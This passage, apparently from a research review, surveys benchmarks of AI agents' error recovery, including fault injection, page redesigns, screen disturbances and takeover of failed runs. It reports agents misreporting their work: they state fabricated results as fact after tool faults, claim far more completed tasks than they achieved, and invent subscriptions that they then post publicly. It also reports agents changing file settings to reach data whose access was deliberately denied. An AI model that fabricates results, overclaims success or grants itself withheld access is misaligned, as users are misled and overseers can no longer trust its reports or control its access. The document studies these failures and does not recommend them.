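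Across all 12 test workflows, simple retries after a lost reply led to duplicate actions in 58% of runs. The unique labels made little difference at first because most of the services ignored them. Once Sah and colleagues made every service recognise repeated requests, the conditional recovery rate rose from 33% to 97%.

However, these results don't show what the models would have chosen to do, because the harness controlled the response to errors. In the simple version, it repeated the request up to three times. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, compared the effects of the model, the harness and the tool's design. When an agent could find out what had happened, the choice of model mattered most, and the leading models almost never duplicated an action. But when an action took effect too late for an early check to find it, or when the same request arrived twice, the tool's design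 accounted for 81% of the explained variation in duplicates and the model for 8%.

Preventing duplicates also doesn't establish whether the action happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed recorded model outputs through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions, with crashes and repeated requests at chosen moments. The simpler versions duplicated actions in 117 of 200 trials and the full version in none. When Xu switched off only the check of the target system after a crash, the software still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had taken place. The full version's safeguards slowed it to about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version.

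### Loud and silent failures

A timeout is a loud fault, because the agent gets an error message. A silent fault looks like success. For example, the agent might receive a list that stops halfway, an out-of-date price, or confirmation of a change that never happened. *OccuBench* (2026) tests the two separately, since an agent can simply retry after a loud fault but has to notice a silent one first. Some silent faults also remain after a retry. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), two fields may contradict each other however often the agent checks them, and the agent earns credit for pointing this out or declining to act.

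*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, November 2026) compared nine types of fault. Four agents worked through 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, in 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Another model compared each final answer with the correct one. It counted an answer as an honest failure if the agent reported that it couldn't get the data or gave no result, and as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. The table shows four of the fault types.

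| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Login required | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |

In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported a total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, because the agent correctly added up the rows it received, but the answer would still mislead a user.

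To check that the content of the reply caused the fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault in the same place and changed only the reply. Agents fabricated an answer in 35% of runs when the reply contained misleading partial data, and in 16% when it was a plain refusal. Fabrication also didn't seem to result from many failed attempts. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that repeated it at most once.

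The two strongest agents recovered about equally well, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated more often when it failed, a difference that a recovery rate alone would not show. DeepSeek-V4 gave a correct answer in 68% of runs and fabricated in 5.5%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a correct answer in 63% and fabricated in 19%.

Telling the agents never to invent values reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but didn't help with incomplete data, probably because the agents hadn't realised that anything was missing. A second, stronger model that monitored the agent and checked its answers against the tools' outputs brought the overall figure down to 10.8%. Fabrication on incomplete data was still 32%, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received.

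After a silent fault, an agent may give a wrong answer because it ignored a warning sign or because it never saw one. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases. In one of its faults, a tool reports that it has changed a flight reservation but leaves it unchanged, and the agent can discover this only by opening the reservation again. Across all the faults, there were 44 runs in which the agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. In 17 of these, the evidence appeared before the agent first used the information. In the other 27, it appeared only afterwards, so the agent needed to check earlier rather than pay more attention to what it had already seen.

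### What outside faults leave out

Fault injection isolates an agent's response to one known problem, because the tester chooses the fault and its timing. It can show whether the agent noticed the problem, what it tried and whether the repair did any damage. But the fault comes from outside, and in most of these tests an error message reports it, so the agent rarely has to look for mistakes in its own earlier work. In the appointment example, an agent could handle every timeout correctly and still leave the booking on 3 May.

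Most of these tests also treat the fault as something the agent should overcome, which can be a problem when the fault is a permission error. Kaynar and colleagues gave agents tasks that required a file whose settings denied all access, and normally stopped the agents from changing those settings. When they removed that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smallest Llama model reached only 4.2%. They count this as recovery, which is reasonable for a test file in a sandbox. On a company's server, an agent that did the same could be giving itself access that someone had deliberately withheld.

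## Tests that change the page layout or the screen

Changes to a page can stop an agent even when the website still works. Owners redesign their sites, pop-ups cover buttons and users change the zoom, so an agent may receive a very different page for the same task. Researchers study this by giving agents the same tasks on altered pages.

How much a change to the page disrupts an agent depends on how the agent operates the page. An agent that works from screenshots has to recognise a button and judge its position. If the search box has moved from the top of the page, the agent may click another white rectangle there. An agent that works from the page code selects elements by their labels and attributes. Renaming a few of these can disrupt it even if the page looks the same to a person, while a complete visual redesign may not affect it at all.

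### Finding an element and replanning a workflow

In the appointment example, the motor-vehicle office had only moved its "Continue" button, so the agent's plan still worked once it found the button. The office could also hide the calendar until the user chooses a branch. An agent that can locate everything on the page would still fail if it kept looking for the calendar. It would have to realise that there is a new step and do that first.

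Locating an element depends mostly on perception. Replanning is closer to recovery, because the agent has to work out why its next step is impossible and find another way to the same goal. A redesign often requires both, so a lower score on a redesigned site doesn't show which the agent lacks.

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether a model could locate the right element on a page. It used 390 steps from saved copies of real web pages. For each step, the model was given one screenshot and one instruction and had to click inside the right element. Each page came in four versions: the original, one with a new visual style and reordered buttons, one zoomed out to 70%, and one with smaller text. The researchers checked by hand that the target was correct and unambiguous in all four.

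Each instruction also had two versions. One named the element, as in "Click on 'Submit' button", and the other gave its position relative to a neighbour, such as the button above "Email". On the original pages, using the position instead of the name reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 65.8% for GTA1, from 86.9% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 91.0% to 35.0% for UI-TARS-1.5. All three are 7-billion-parameter models built on the same base, so the differences between them come from their later training.

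These losses of 27 to 56 percentage points come from the wording of the instruction, not from a changed page. They show that the models handle spatial relations badly, but they don't show that a redesign would halve accuracy. Zooming out to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points, and smaller text made no clear difference. The new visual style changed the outcome of 15% of attempts, but average accuracy barely moved because 378 attempts got worse and 320 got better.

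Small drops in an agent's accuracy at locating page elements can matter over a whole task. GTA1 hit 92.8% of named elements on the original pages and 89.2% when zoomed out. At those rates, if a task needs ten correct clicks and the agent can't correct a miss, zooming out lowers its chance of success from 47% to 32%. If the agent notices every miss and gets one more try with the same odds, the chance falls only from 95% to 89%. So two agents that are equally sensitive to zoom could get very different scores if one recovers from misses better.

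### The same websites in six designs

Ishmam and Marino (2026) changed entire websites in *TIMEWARP*. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interchangeable designs for the same content. Designs 1 to 5 follow the history of the web from about 2000 to 2025, and design 6 is a plain interface from no particular era. The same 231 goals apply to every design, making 1,386 tasks. For one goal, the agent must find the vegetables that the encyclopedia lists as sources of vitamin K and check whether the shop sells them.

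The designs differ in workflow as well as appearance. The encyclopedia's 2001 design has its search box at the bottom of the page and offers no suggestions, so the agent has to type an article's exact title. The 2024 news site hides its search box behind an icon, and the 2025 shop shows pop-up adverts. The average number of links, buttons and other controls on a shop page ranges from 4 to 35 across the designs.

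People completed 97.1% of the goals on every design, but they tried all six designs only for the harder goals and those they had failed at first. The table shows success rates for two models without extra training. The text outline, or accessibility tree, lists the elements on the page. The numbered screenshot labels each element that the agent can use.

| Model and input | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 | Design 6 |
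|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, text outline | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, numbered screenshot | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-3 12B, text outline | 19.7% | 15.2% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 15.8% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B, numbered screenshot | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-3 12B, plain screenshot | 8.7% | 8.1% | 8.4% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 8.1% |

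Qwen-3 VL did about eight times as well on design 4 as on design 1 when it used numbered screenshots, but its performance varied much less when it used the text outline. Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents are more vulnerable to redesigns when they rely on images, probably because the appearance of these sites changed more than their code.

That conclusion needs some care because Gemma's results with plain screenshots were steady, so part of the problem may be the numbered labels rather than the images themselves. Qwen-3 VL was also steady with plain screenshots, but only because it failed nearly every task. Text also has an advantage on this test because an agent can achieve about three quarters of the goals without seeing the page.

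Similar averages can also hide differences on individual goals. Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, scored between 18% and 23% on every design, yet for 75% of the goals it succeeded on at least one design and failed on another. Some of this variation is chance, because agents also get mixed results when they repeat a task on an unchanged page.

### Training on one design or several

Ishmam and Marino then trained Qwen-3 4B on examples from different sets of designs and tested it on all six.

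| Training examples from | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 | Design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Design 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |
| All six designs | 39.8% | 35.6% | 40.8% | 36.6% | 34.9% | 38.5% |

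Training on the oldest design raised the model's score on that design by one point but cut its score on design 5 by about half. Training on designs 1 to 5 raised its score on design 6, which was not in the training data, from 23.0% to 29.7%. But five designs also supply about five times as many examples as one, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from variety.

Training on all six designs raised the overall success rate from 20.4% to 37.7%. For each training goal, a person corrected a written plan using one design, and GPT-5 then carried out the plan on all six to produce the examples. The small model learned to imitate GPT-5's reasoning, plans and notes as well as its actions. When it imitated only the actions, again from all six designs, it scored 18.5%, slightly worse than with no training, so the variety of designs alone doesn't explain the gain.

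The full method didn't help every model. Llama-3.1 8B rose from 0.7% to 27.0%, but Qwen-3 4B Thinking, a version that reasons at length before acting, fell from 28.8% to 27.4%.

Ishmam and Marino also give a mathematical reason to expect variety to help. Suppose a developer trains on $k$ designs, with $M$ examples from each, and that future designs come from the same distribution as these. With high probability, the model's expected imitation error on a new design exceeds its training error by at most

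$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{kM}} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the model and the required confidence. More examples of one design shrink only the left-hand term, while more designs shrink both. The constant $c$ is far too large for a real model to yield a useful number, and the bound concerns imitation error rather than completed tasks, so it indicates only a direction.

In *GUI-Perturbed*, training UI-TARS-1.5 on altered pages didn't make it less sensitive to zoom, even with 25,000 examples. The training adjusted only a tiny share of the model's parameters. Ishmam and Marino found that this kind of light training did much worse than full training on their websites, which may explain why the two studies got different results.

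### A page that looks the same but works differently

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed one thing at a time on ten websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. They generated the sites for the test, so models are less likely to have seen them before. Eight models attempted 149 tasks on the unchanged sites and again under each change, with up to 100 steps per run. Scores are the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a field correctly.

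| Change to the site | Average of eight models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 55.5% | 55.0% |
| Split text, hidden elements and decoys in the page code | 50% | 49.6% | 51.5% |
| Moved, rotated or resized elements | 46% | 49.1% | 41.6% |
| Pop-ups | 43% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
| Double click needed, with a notice | 31% | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Double click needed, without a notice | 26% | 23.4% | 28.9% |

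The visual changes and the code changes had a limited effect on the agents' performance. The agents received both screenshots and page code, so when one became confusing, they could often use the other. An agent with only one of the two might be affected more.

The largest losses came from requiring a double click on some elements that normally respond to a single click, without moving anything on the page. In the version without a notice, a single click only selected the element, so an agent could click the right element and get no further. People still completed every task and needed 7.7 steps on average instead of 7.0. GPT-5.2 went from 66 steps to 96, close to the limit.

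Many agents repeated themselves. Even on the unchanged sites, 58% of runs contained the same action twice in a row, and this rose to 96% when the site required a double click. One agent performed the same action 92 times in a row. It showed persistence without recovery, because it had plenty of attempts left but didn't use them to test another explanation.

The absolute scores may underestimate what these models could do with a better harness, the software around them. On the unchanged sites, people finished the tasks in seven steps, while the models averaged between 49 and 80 and still missed about half of the checkpoints. The comparison with the unchanged sites is still useful.

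### Pop-ups, stray clicks and other disturbances

On a desktop, events outside the task can also change the screen. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds each of nine everyday disturbances to the 369 OSWorld tasks, giving 3,321 disturbed tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did best of the nine existing models tested. The table compares it with an improved agent, which combines a further-trained version of the same model with a second model that describes each change on the screen.

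| Disturbance | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 27.8% |
| Pop-up | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Changed screen resolution | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| Marks drawn on the screen | 23.3% | 27.3% |
| Subtitles across the screen | 22.8% | 26.5% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% | 21.2% |
| Stray click on a menu or button | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| Minimised window | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| No network connection | 22.0% | 23.1% |
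| Login check | 10.5% | 20.2% |

Pop-ups more than halved UI-TARS-1.5's success rate, and it sometimes clicked them even when they didn't cover its target. However, Sun and colleagues show an example pop-up with an instruction to click at certain screen coordinates. This is more like a trap than an ordinary chat notification, so everyday pop-ups may have a smaller effect.

The six general-purpose models in the study completed 4% to 11% of the undisturbed tasks, too few to learn much from most of their drops under disturbance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 16 of 369 tasks (4.2%) without a disturbance and an average of about eight (2.3%) with one. Every agent also had at most 15 steps to finish a task, which left little room for recovery.

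The improved agent's gains are also hard to interpret, partly because Sun and colleagues trained it on 128 tasks from the same benchmark. Its second model also checks the computer before the task begins and requests a fresh start if it finds a problem. A fresh start can remove a login check during a test, but the check would remain in real use, where the right response might be to ask the user to log in.

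### Stronger and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. StressWeb tested the strongest models of the four studies, and they were not clearly more robust than the rest. When elements moved or changed size, GPT-5.2 kept 88% of the score it had earned on the unchanged sites, and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 76%. The open-weight models Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V kept 85% and 82%.

Ishmam and Marino also report a small trial in which GPT-5 completed 60% to 70% of a subset of tasks across the six designs. But their method gives GPT-5 a draft plan and the expected answer, so the trial provides little evidence of how it would handle a redesign without that help.

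None of the four studies tested an agent built on a model released in 2026, so they don't show whether today's leading agents share these weaknesses. High scores on OSWorld-Verified don't rule them out, because a model can do well on familiar screens and badly under slightly different conditions. UI-TARS-1.5 scored 89.7% on a standard test of finding elements, but only 35.0% when Wang, Sikka and colleagues described the target by its position. Testing the newest models would give clearer results, because the success rate of an agent that completes most tasks undisturbed can fall much further than that of one that completes 4%.

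### Whether the agent noticed

An agent that reads each page afresh can adapt to a redesign without noticing the change, so it has no failure to detect or repair. A good score on changed layouts is therefore evidence that the agent can adapt, but little evidence that it could find and correct a wrong date it entered 20 steps earlier.

A drop in score is no easier to interpret. An agent that clicks the empty space where "Continue" used to be may assume that the click worked and report a completed booking. It may see that the page hasn't moved on but be unable to find the button, or it may tell the user that the site has changed and stop. A test that checks only for a confirmed appointment records all three outcomes as the same failure, although the false report is most likely to harm the user.

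Bai and colleagues came closer to separating these cases by comparing the tasks agents said they had completed with the tasks they had actually completed. Agents claimed too many successes even on the unchanged sites. Under the double-click changes, claimed successes reached 5.3 times the true number, so many agents either missed the failure or didn't report it. The long runs of repeated clicks are harder to interpret, since an agent may repeat an action because it hasn't noticed that nothing happened or because it has no better idea.

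When Sun and colleagues closed or minimised a window during a task, agents often noticed that it was gone but attributed this to their own previous action. An agent that makes this mistake may try to undo a correct step.

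## Tests that start from the agent's own mistakes

In a takeover test, an agent starts from the state and history left by a failed run and tries to finish the task. The failed run may be the agent's own or another agent's, so the test uses a mistake that an agent actually made rather than a fault that a tester invented.

Studying recovery in ordinary runs is slow because the tester has to wait for the agent to make a mistake. In a takeover test, every run starts with a mistake the tester already knows about. The tester can give several agents the same mistake and choose how many steps pass before they take over. In the appointment example, an agent could take over at step 6, just after the wrong date went into the form, or at step 30, when the wrong date is also in the calendar and the email.

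### Starting from another model's failed run

Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, published an early takeover test in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (August 2025). The test uses tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which agents type commands instead of using a graphical interface. GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, attempted the tasks first, and five stronger models then took over its failed runs.

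From a clean start, the five models completed 26.3% of the tasks on average. When they took over a failed run, they completed 11.2%. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place to third, while GPT-5, which had completed only 20.2% from a clean start, came first. The average fell partly because the takeover test leaves out the tasks that GPT-4o-mini had completed, which were probably easier. This omission doesn't readily explain the change in ranking, since all five models took over the same runs.

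Letta concluded that recovery is "not correlated with raw problem-solving strength", but its five models are too few to establish that. Among the six models that Hu and colleagues tested in 2026, those that succeeded more often from a clean start generally also recovered more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89. However, those six ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation likely. The workshop paper, *Recovery-Bench* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), claims more cautiously that recovery "differs markedly" from performance in a fresh context.

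Letta also varied what the new model received. Models that got only the altered machine, with no record of what had happened to it, did worse than from a clean start. Adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered their scores further, and the complete record lowered them most. This fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that a history full of mistakes leads to more mistakes, though it is surprising at first because a full record should help an agent find the error.

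### Inheriting an error and inheriting a task

An agent that takes over a failed run has to cope with both the error and a half-finished task that it didn't begin. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, separated these two effects in agents that operate phones. They replayed 312 failed runs and let a new agent take over either one step before the first error or immediately after it. A language model had marked the errors, and about 91% of its labels in a sample matched those of human reviewers. The last two rows of the table show results for harnesses that run Gemini Flash 3.0.

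| Agent | Clean start | Takeover before the error | Takeover after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 46.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.8% | 46.2% | 42.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 62.5% | 49.7% | 44.2% |
| FinalRun | 68.3% | 43.3% | 39.1% |
| MobileRun | 79.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |

FinalRun lost 25 percentage points just from continuing another agent's correct work and only four more from the error. Without the middle column, a tester would have attributed the whole loss to poor recovery. After the error, FinalRun did no better than the plain model inside it, though it had done much better from a clean start. The two newer Gemini models lost almost nothing at either point, but the errors had not yet had time to spread.

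In a smaller set of 80 human-checked cases, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B and Gemini Flash 3.5 each completed 45 of the tasks from a clean start. After the error, GUI-Owl completed 26 and Gemini completed 34.

Lim and colleagues also compared two ways of helping an agent. Returning it to the step before the error raised success by 8.8 points when the error came after at most three steps, but by only 3.4 points when it came after seven or more. They also tried giving the agent one good next action, taken from a run that later succeeded. Compared with an action from a run that later failed, this made no useful difference for early errors but raised success by 5.9 points for late ones. After a late error, the agent has a long history to work through, and another attempt at the same step may help it less than being given a good next action.

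### Errors that spread before anyone notices

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested desktop agents up to five steps after a mistake. Experts went through failed OSWorld runs by 12 agents, found the action that caused each failure, and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. This produced 1,216 test cases.

Agents recovered less often as the delay grew. When it increased from one step to five, Qwen3-VL-Plus's recovery rate fell from 46.1% to 33.5% and GPT 5.1's from 16.5% to 11.2%. Bu and colleagues also report results for a delay of zero, but they describe it once as just before the error and once as just after it, so the comparison starting at one step is more reliable.

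The kind of mistake mattered even more. On average, agents recovered from 45% of typing errors and 43% of clicks on the wrong button, but from only 13% of cases where they had worked on the wrong file, slide or range of cells. A wrong click usually has a visible effect, while the wrong spreadsheet column looks much like the right one.

Five steps is a short delay compared with one run that Hu and colleagues describe. A user asked an agent to find every recurring charge in a bank account, list the most expensive ones in a memo and post about them on a professional network. The bank's website listed seven automatic payments, but the agent opened none of them and left the site at step 14. At step 32 it wrote four invented subscriptions into the memo. It saved the memo at step 54 and posted the same list at step 64.

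To study such cases, Hu and colleagues built OS-RecoveryEval from failures on the 184 tasks of MyPCBench. Six models each attempted every task three times, and a model's failure on a task counted only if all three attempts failed. This left 619 failed runs. Ten graduate students in AI marked the root cause of each failure, defined as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. They also repaired unrelated earlier mistakes, so each run contained exactly one error.

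The researchers then replayed each run and handed control back to the model that had made the mistake, either immediately or 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps later. They skipped a delay if the run had already ended or the error had become obvious, which left 2,250 takeover states. Each model got one attempt per state and could see only the 20 most recent screenshots. The table shows how many states the models recovered from without help. The weaker models are EvoCUA-32B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenCUA-72B.

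| Steps since the error | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi-K3 | Three weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 27 | 15 of 51 | 10 of 59 | 16 of 482 |
| 5 | 4 of 16 | 8 of 31 | 5 of 39 | 7 of 397 |
| 10 | 3 of 14 | 5 of 23 | 3 of 29 | 5 of 335 |
| 15 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 16 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 275 |
| 20 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 16 | 2 of 217 |
| 25 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 161 |
| All | 21.7% | 23.7% | 12.0% | 1.8% |

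Claude Opus 4.8 recovered slightly more often than GPT 5.5, although it completed fewer tasks from a clean start (68.9% compared with 85.0%). Each model faced a different set of failures, so their recovery rates are not directly comparable.

After a 25-step delay, no model recovered from any error. By then the screenshot of the error was no longer in the agent's memory, and Hu and colleagues think this is a main reason for the drop. But the numbers are small. Even if Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 had kept their recovery rates from the 20-step delay, there would have been a 13% chance that neither recovered from any of its states at 25 steps. Including EvoCUA-32B lowers that chance to about 3%, so the drop is probably real. However, an error also does more damage in five extra steps, which could also explain the drop. Repeating the test with a larger memory and the same delays would separate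 the two explanations.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

Hu and colleagues also examined the stages of recovery separately. To measure whether the agent noticed an error, they checked whether its reasoning after the takeover mentioned an earlier problem. The six models mentioned one in 20% to 38% of runs, GPT 5.5 most often. Many of these errors gave the agent little evidence of a problem, since 60% became identifiable only at the last step of the original run.

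The researchers then repeated every takeover with two kinds of hint. In the first, they told the agent only that an earlier error had caused the task to fail. In the second, they also named the step, the application and the type of error.

| Model | No hint | Told that there was an error | Also told where and what kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
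| Kimi-K3 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| Three weaker models | 1.8% | 2.8% | 4.6% |

For the three leading models together, the general warning raised recovery by 6 points and the detailed hint by 19. Finding the cause was therefore a larger obstacle than learning that something had gone wrong. The 19-point gain slightly overstates the value of knowing where the error is, because the hint also gave the type of error, which helps with the repair. Even with the detailed hint, the leading models failed in 58% to 69% of cases. Outside a test, a user who complains that the result is wrong gives the agent something like the general warning, but few users could give the detailed hint.

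The help that models needed depended on the type of error. Immediately after the error, models recovered unaided from 48 states, 33 of which involved slips such as a misplaced click or a typing mistake. The general warning added 15 recoveries, nearly all after the agent had misread something, probably because the agent went back and looked again. The detailed hint added 23 more, mostly after planning mistakes. No model recovered from a planning mistake without being told where the mistake was, because a bad plan carried out correctly produces screens that look fine.

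Noticing an error also doesn't help much if the agent can't carry out the repair. In Bu and colleagues' test, GPT 5.1 noticed about a third of errors with or without Jedi-7B, a small model that works out where to click. But at a delay of one step, it recovered from 44.2% of errors with Jedi-7B and only 16.5% without it.

### Repairing only what is on the screen

In the subscription example, an agent that takes over after step 64 sees a published post with false information. If it only edited the post, which Hu and colleagues call "symptom patching", the saved memo would still be wrong and the agent still wouldn't know the real charges. It has to return to the bank's website, read the seven automatic payments, rewrite the memo and then correct the post.

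They examined 1,539 takeover states in which the error had spread to at least one other application. Without a hint, agents returned to the application where the error began in only 33% of runs, and no agent recovered without doing so. In many of the other 67%, the agent had probably not noticed the error and was carrying on with the task rather than trying to patch it. The runs with a general warning are better evidence because every agent knew there was an error, yet only 39% returned to its source.

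The visible symptom of an error is easier to fix than its cause for several reasons. An agent chooses its next action largely from the current screen, and once an error has spread, that screen shows the latest consequence rather than the cause. Correcting that consequence is quick and makes the screen look right. Going back to the cause means working out where the information came from and redoing steps that seemed finished. Agents have also had little practice at going back. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *GUI-Reflection* that most models for operating screens learn from nearly error-free runs.

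When the hint named the application, 93% of agents returned to it. About one in ten of those completed the task, roughly the same share as among agents that had returned unaided. Most of these states came from the three weaker models, which could rarely complete the tasks even from a clean start, so the leading models may do better once they reach the source.

### Returning the machine to an earlier state

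An agent can also recover by undoing its mistake and continuing from the state before it. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReTRACE, a framework that tests whether agents can do this with ordinary clicks and keystrokes, without a reset button or a browser's stored history.

The difficulty for the tester is to decide whether the agent has really restored the earlier state. Two screens can look identical while a hidden settings file differs. ReTRACE therefore counts a state as restored if the same later actions produce the same result from it. Let $\hat{s}$ be the state that the agent reached and $a_k, \dots, a_n$ the remaining actions of a run that had originally succeeded. The agent passes if

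$$\Phi\bigl(T(\hat{s};\, a_k, \dots, a_n)\bigr) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{similarity}(\hat{o}, o) \geq 0.99,$$

where $T$ carries out the actions, $\Phi$ is the benchmark's own check that the task is complete, and the second condition compares the agent's screenshot $\hat{o}$ with the original one, $o$.

Suppose the original run selected a paragraph and then pressed the "Bold" button. The agent closes a menu it opened by mistake but loses the selection. The screen is nearly the same, but pressing "Bold" now changes nothing, so the replay fails.

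Bang and colleagues started with runs in which the model had completed a task on OSWorld or WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. They replayed each run three times and kept only those that succeeded every time, since otherwise a failed replay might be due to chance. They then stopped each run partway through, had the same model deliberately go off course for a step or more, and gave it a limited number of steps to recover before replaying the rest of the original run.

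Bang and colleagues compared two conditions. In implicit recovery, the agent continued with the user's task. In explicit recovery, they told it to restore the earlier state and showed it a screenshot of that state. On tests that required undoing a short detour, explicit instructions raised the success rate by 17.9 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B gained most. EvoCUA-32B, which had extra training on computer tasks, restored less than 1% of states on its own and gained little. Bang and colleagues conclude that the skill is "latent rather than absent" in current agents, and that heavy training on runs that only go forward may weaken it.

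The comparison is somewhat unfair to agents left to themselves because nobody asked them to return to the earlier state. An agent that corrects its mistake and moves on to the next step has recovered in the ordinary sense but fails this test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the earlier state in 27% of cases when it had at most two steps and in 6% when it had ten. More steps should not make an agent worse at undoing a mistake, so probably some agents repaired the mistake and then went past the target state, while others went further astray. The score doesn't distinguish between them.

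### Whether the skill is latent

If agents could already recover from errors and only needed to be told to, telling them should help them complete more tasks. Bang and colleagues tested this on OSWorld. A second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, monitored each run for errors and chose a step to return to. The agent then had ten steps to restore that state before continuing the task.

| Model | Without restoring | With restoring |
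|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |

Two models improved slightly and two got worse. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and for some models the variation between runs was larger than the change. In a separate experiment with three runs per setting, Qwen3.5-9B gained between 0.8 and 4.9 points, depending on how much of the earlier history it received.

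These results are consistent with the claim that agents can restore a state when told to, because completing a task also requires the second model to spot the error and choose the right step, and the agent to do better on its next attempt. A failed restoration can also do harm. In one run, a terminal window still covered the screen after the attempt, but the agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as if the list of fonts were open.

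A more reliable undo would help agents recover from mistakes. Bang and colleagues took EvoCUA-32B's failed runs and restored earlier states perfectly by replaying the recorded actions. Continuing from those states succeeded more often than restarting the task, especially when the agent had only one or two attempts.

The harness can also help a model recover. On the 80 human-checked phone tasks, Gemini Flash 3.0 recovered in 27.5% of cases by itself and in 67.5% inside MobileRun, a harness that makes the model reassess the situation and plan again. This is one of the largest differences in these studies, but MobileRun also raised the model's clean-start success on the same tasks from 40.0% to 78.8%, so most of the gain seems to come from better general performance.

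A single setting, such as whether reasoning is on, can change how often an agent recovers. Lim and colleagues found that Gemini Flash 3.0 recovered in 41.3% of cases with reasoning off and 27.5% with it on, while GPT-5.6 Terra recovered in 27.5% with it off and 45.0% with it on.

"Latent" therefore fairly describes one part of recovery, undoing a recent mistake when someone has told the agent what the right state looks like. The explicit instructions in ReTRACE removed the need to notice the error or find its cause. Hu and colleagues' hints did much the same for older errors, but the leading models still failed more than half the time, so in those cases they lacked more than a prompt.

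### Training agents to recover

Training can teach an agent to recover from mistakes when instructions alone don't. Hu and colleagues created practice material by linking OSWorld tasks into longer workflows, in which a later application needs a value from an earlier one. They knew the correct value at every step, so a program could find the first mistake in a failed run. They then gave a model increasingly detailed hints until it repaired the damage, and removed the hints before using the repair as a training example. This produced 8,577 examples of an agent starting from an error and finishing the task.

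They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had recovered from only 2 of its 571 failed states. But the same model had produced 78% of the repairs in the training examples, with the hints and up to 24 attempts at each one. It must already have had some ability to repair errors, at least on these artificial workflows.

| Measure | Before training | After training on recovery | After training on successful runs |
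|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the error | 19.8% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Recovered | 0.35% | 10.33% | 0.35% |
| Clean-start success on MyPCBench | 9.2% | 24.5% | 13.8% |

In the control, shown in the right-hand column, the same amount of training on successful runs improved clean-start performance a little but did not change recovery. Recovery training improved both, and it also raised clean-start scores on two other benchmarks. These clean-start gains make sense because every long task includes some mistakes that the agent has to repair.

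The trained model still did not recover from any mistakes at delays of 20 or 25 steps. The training examples used the same format and six delays as the test, so familiarity with the set-up may explain part of the improvement.

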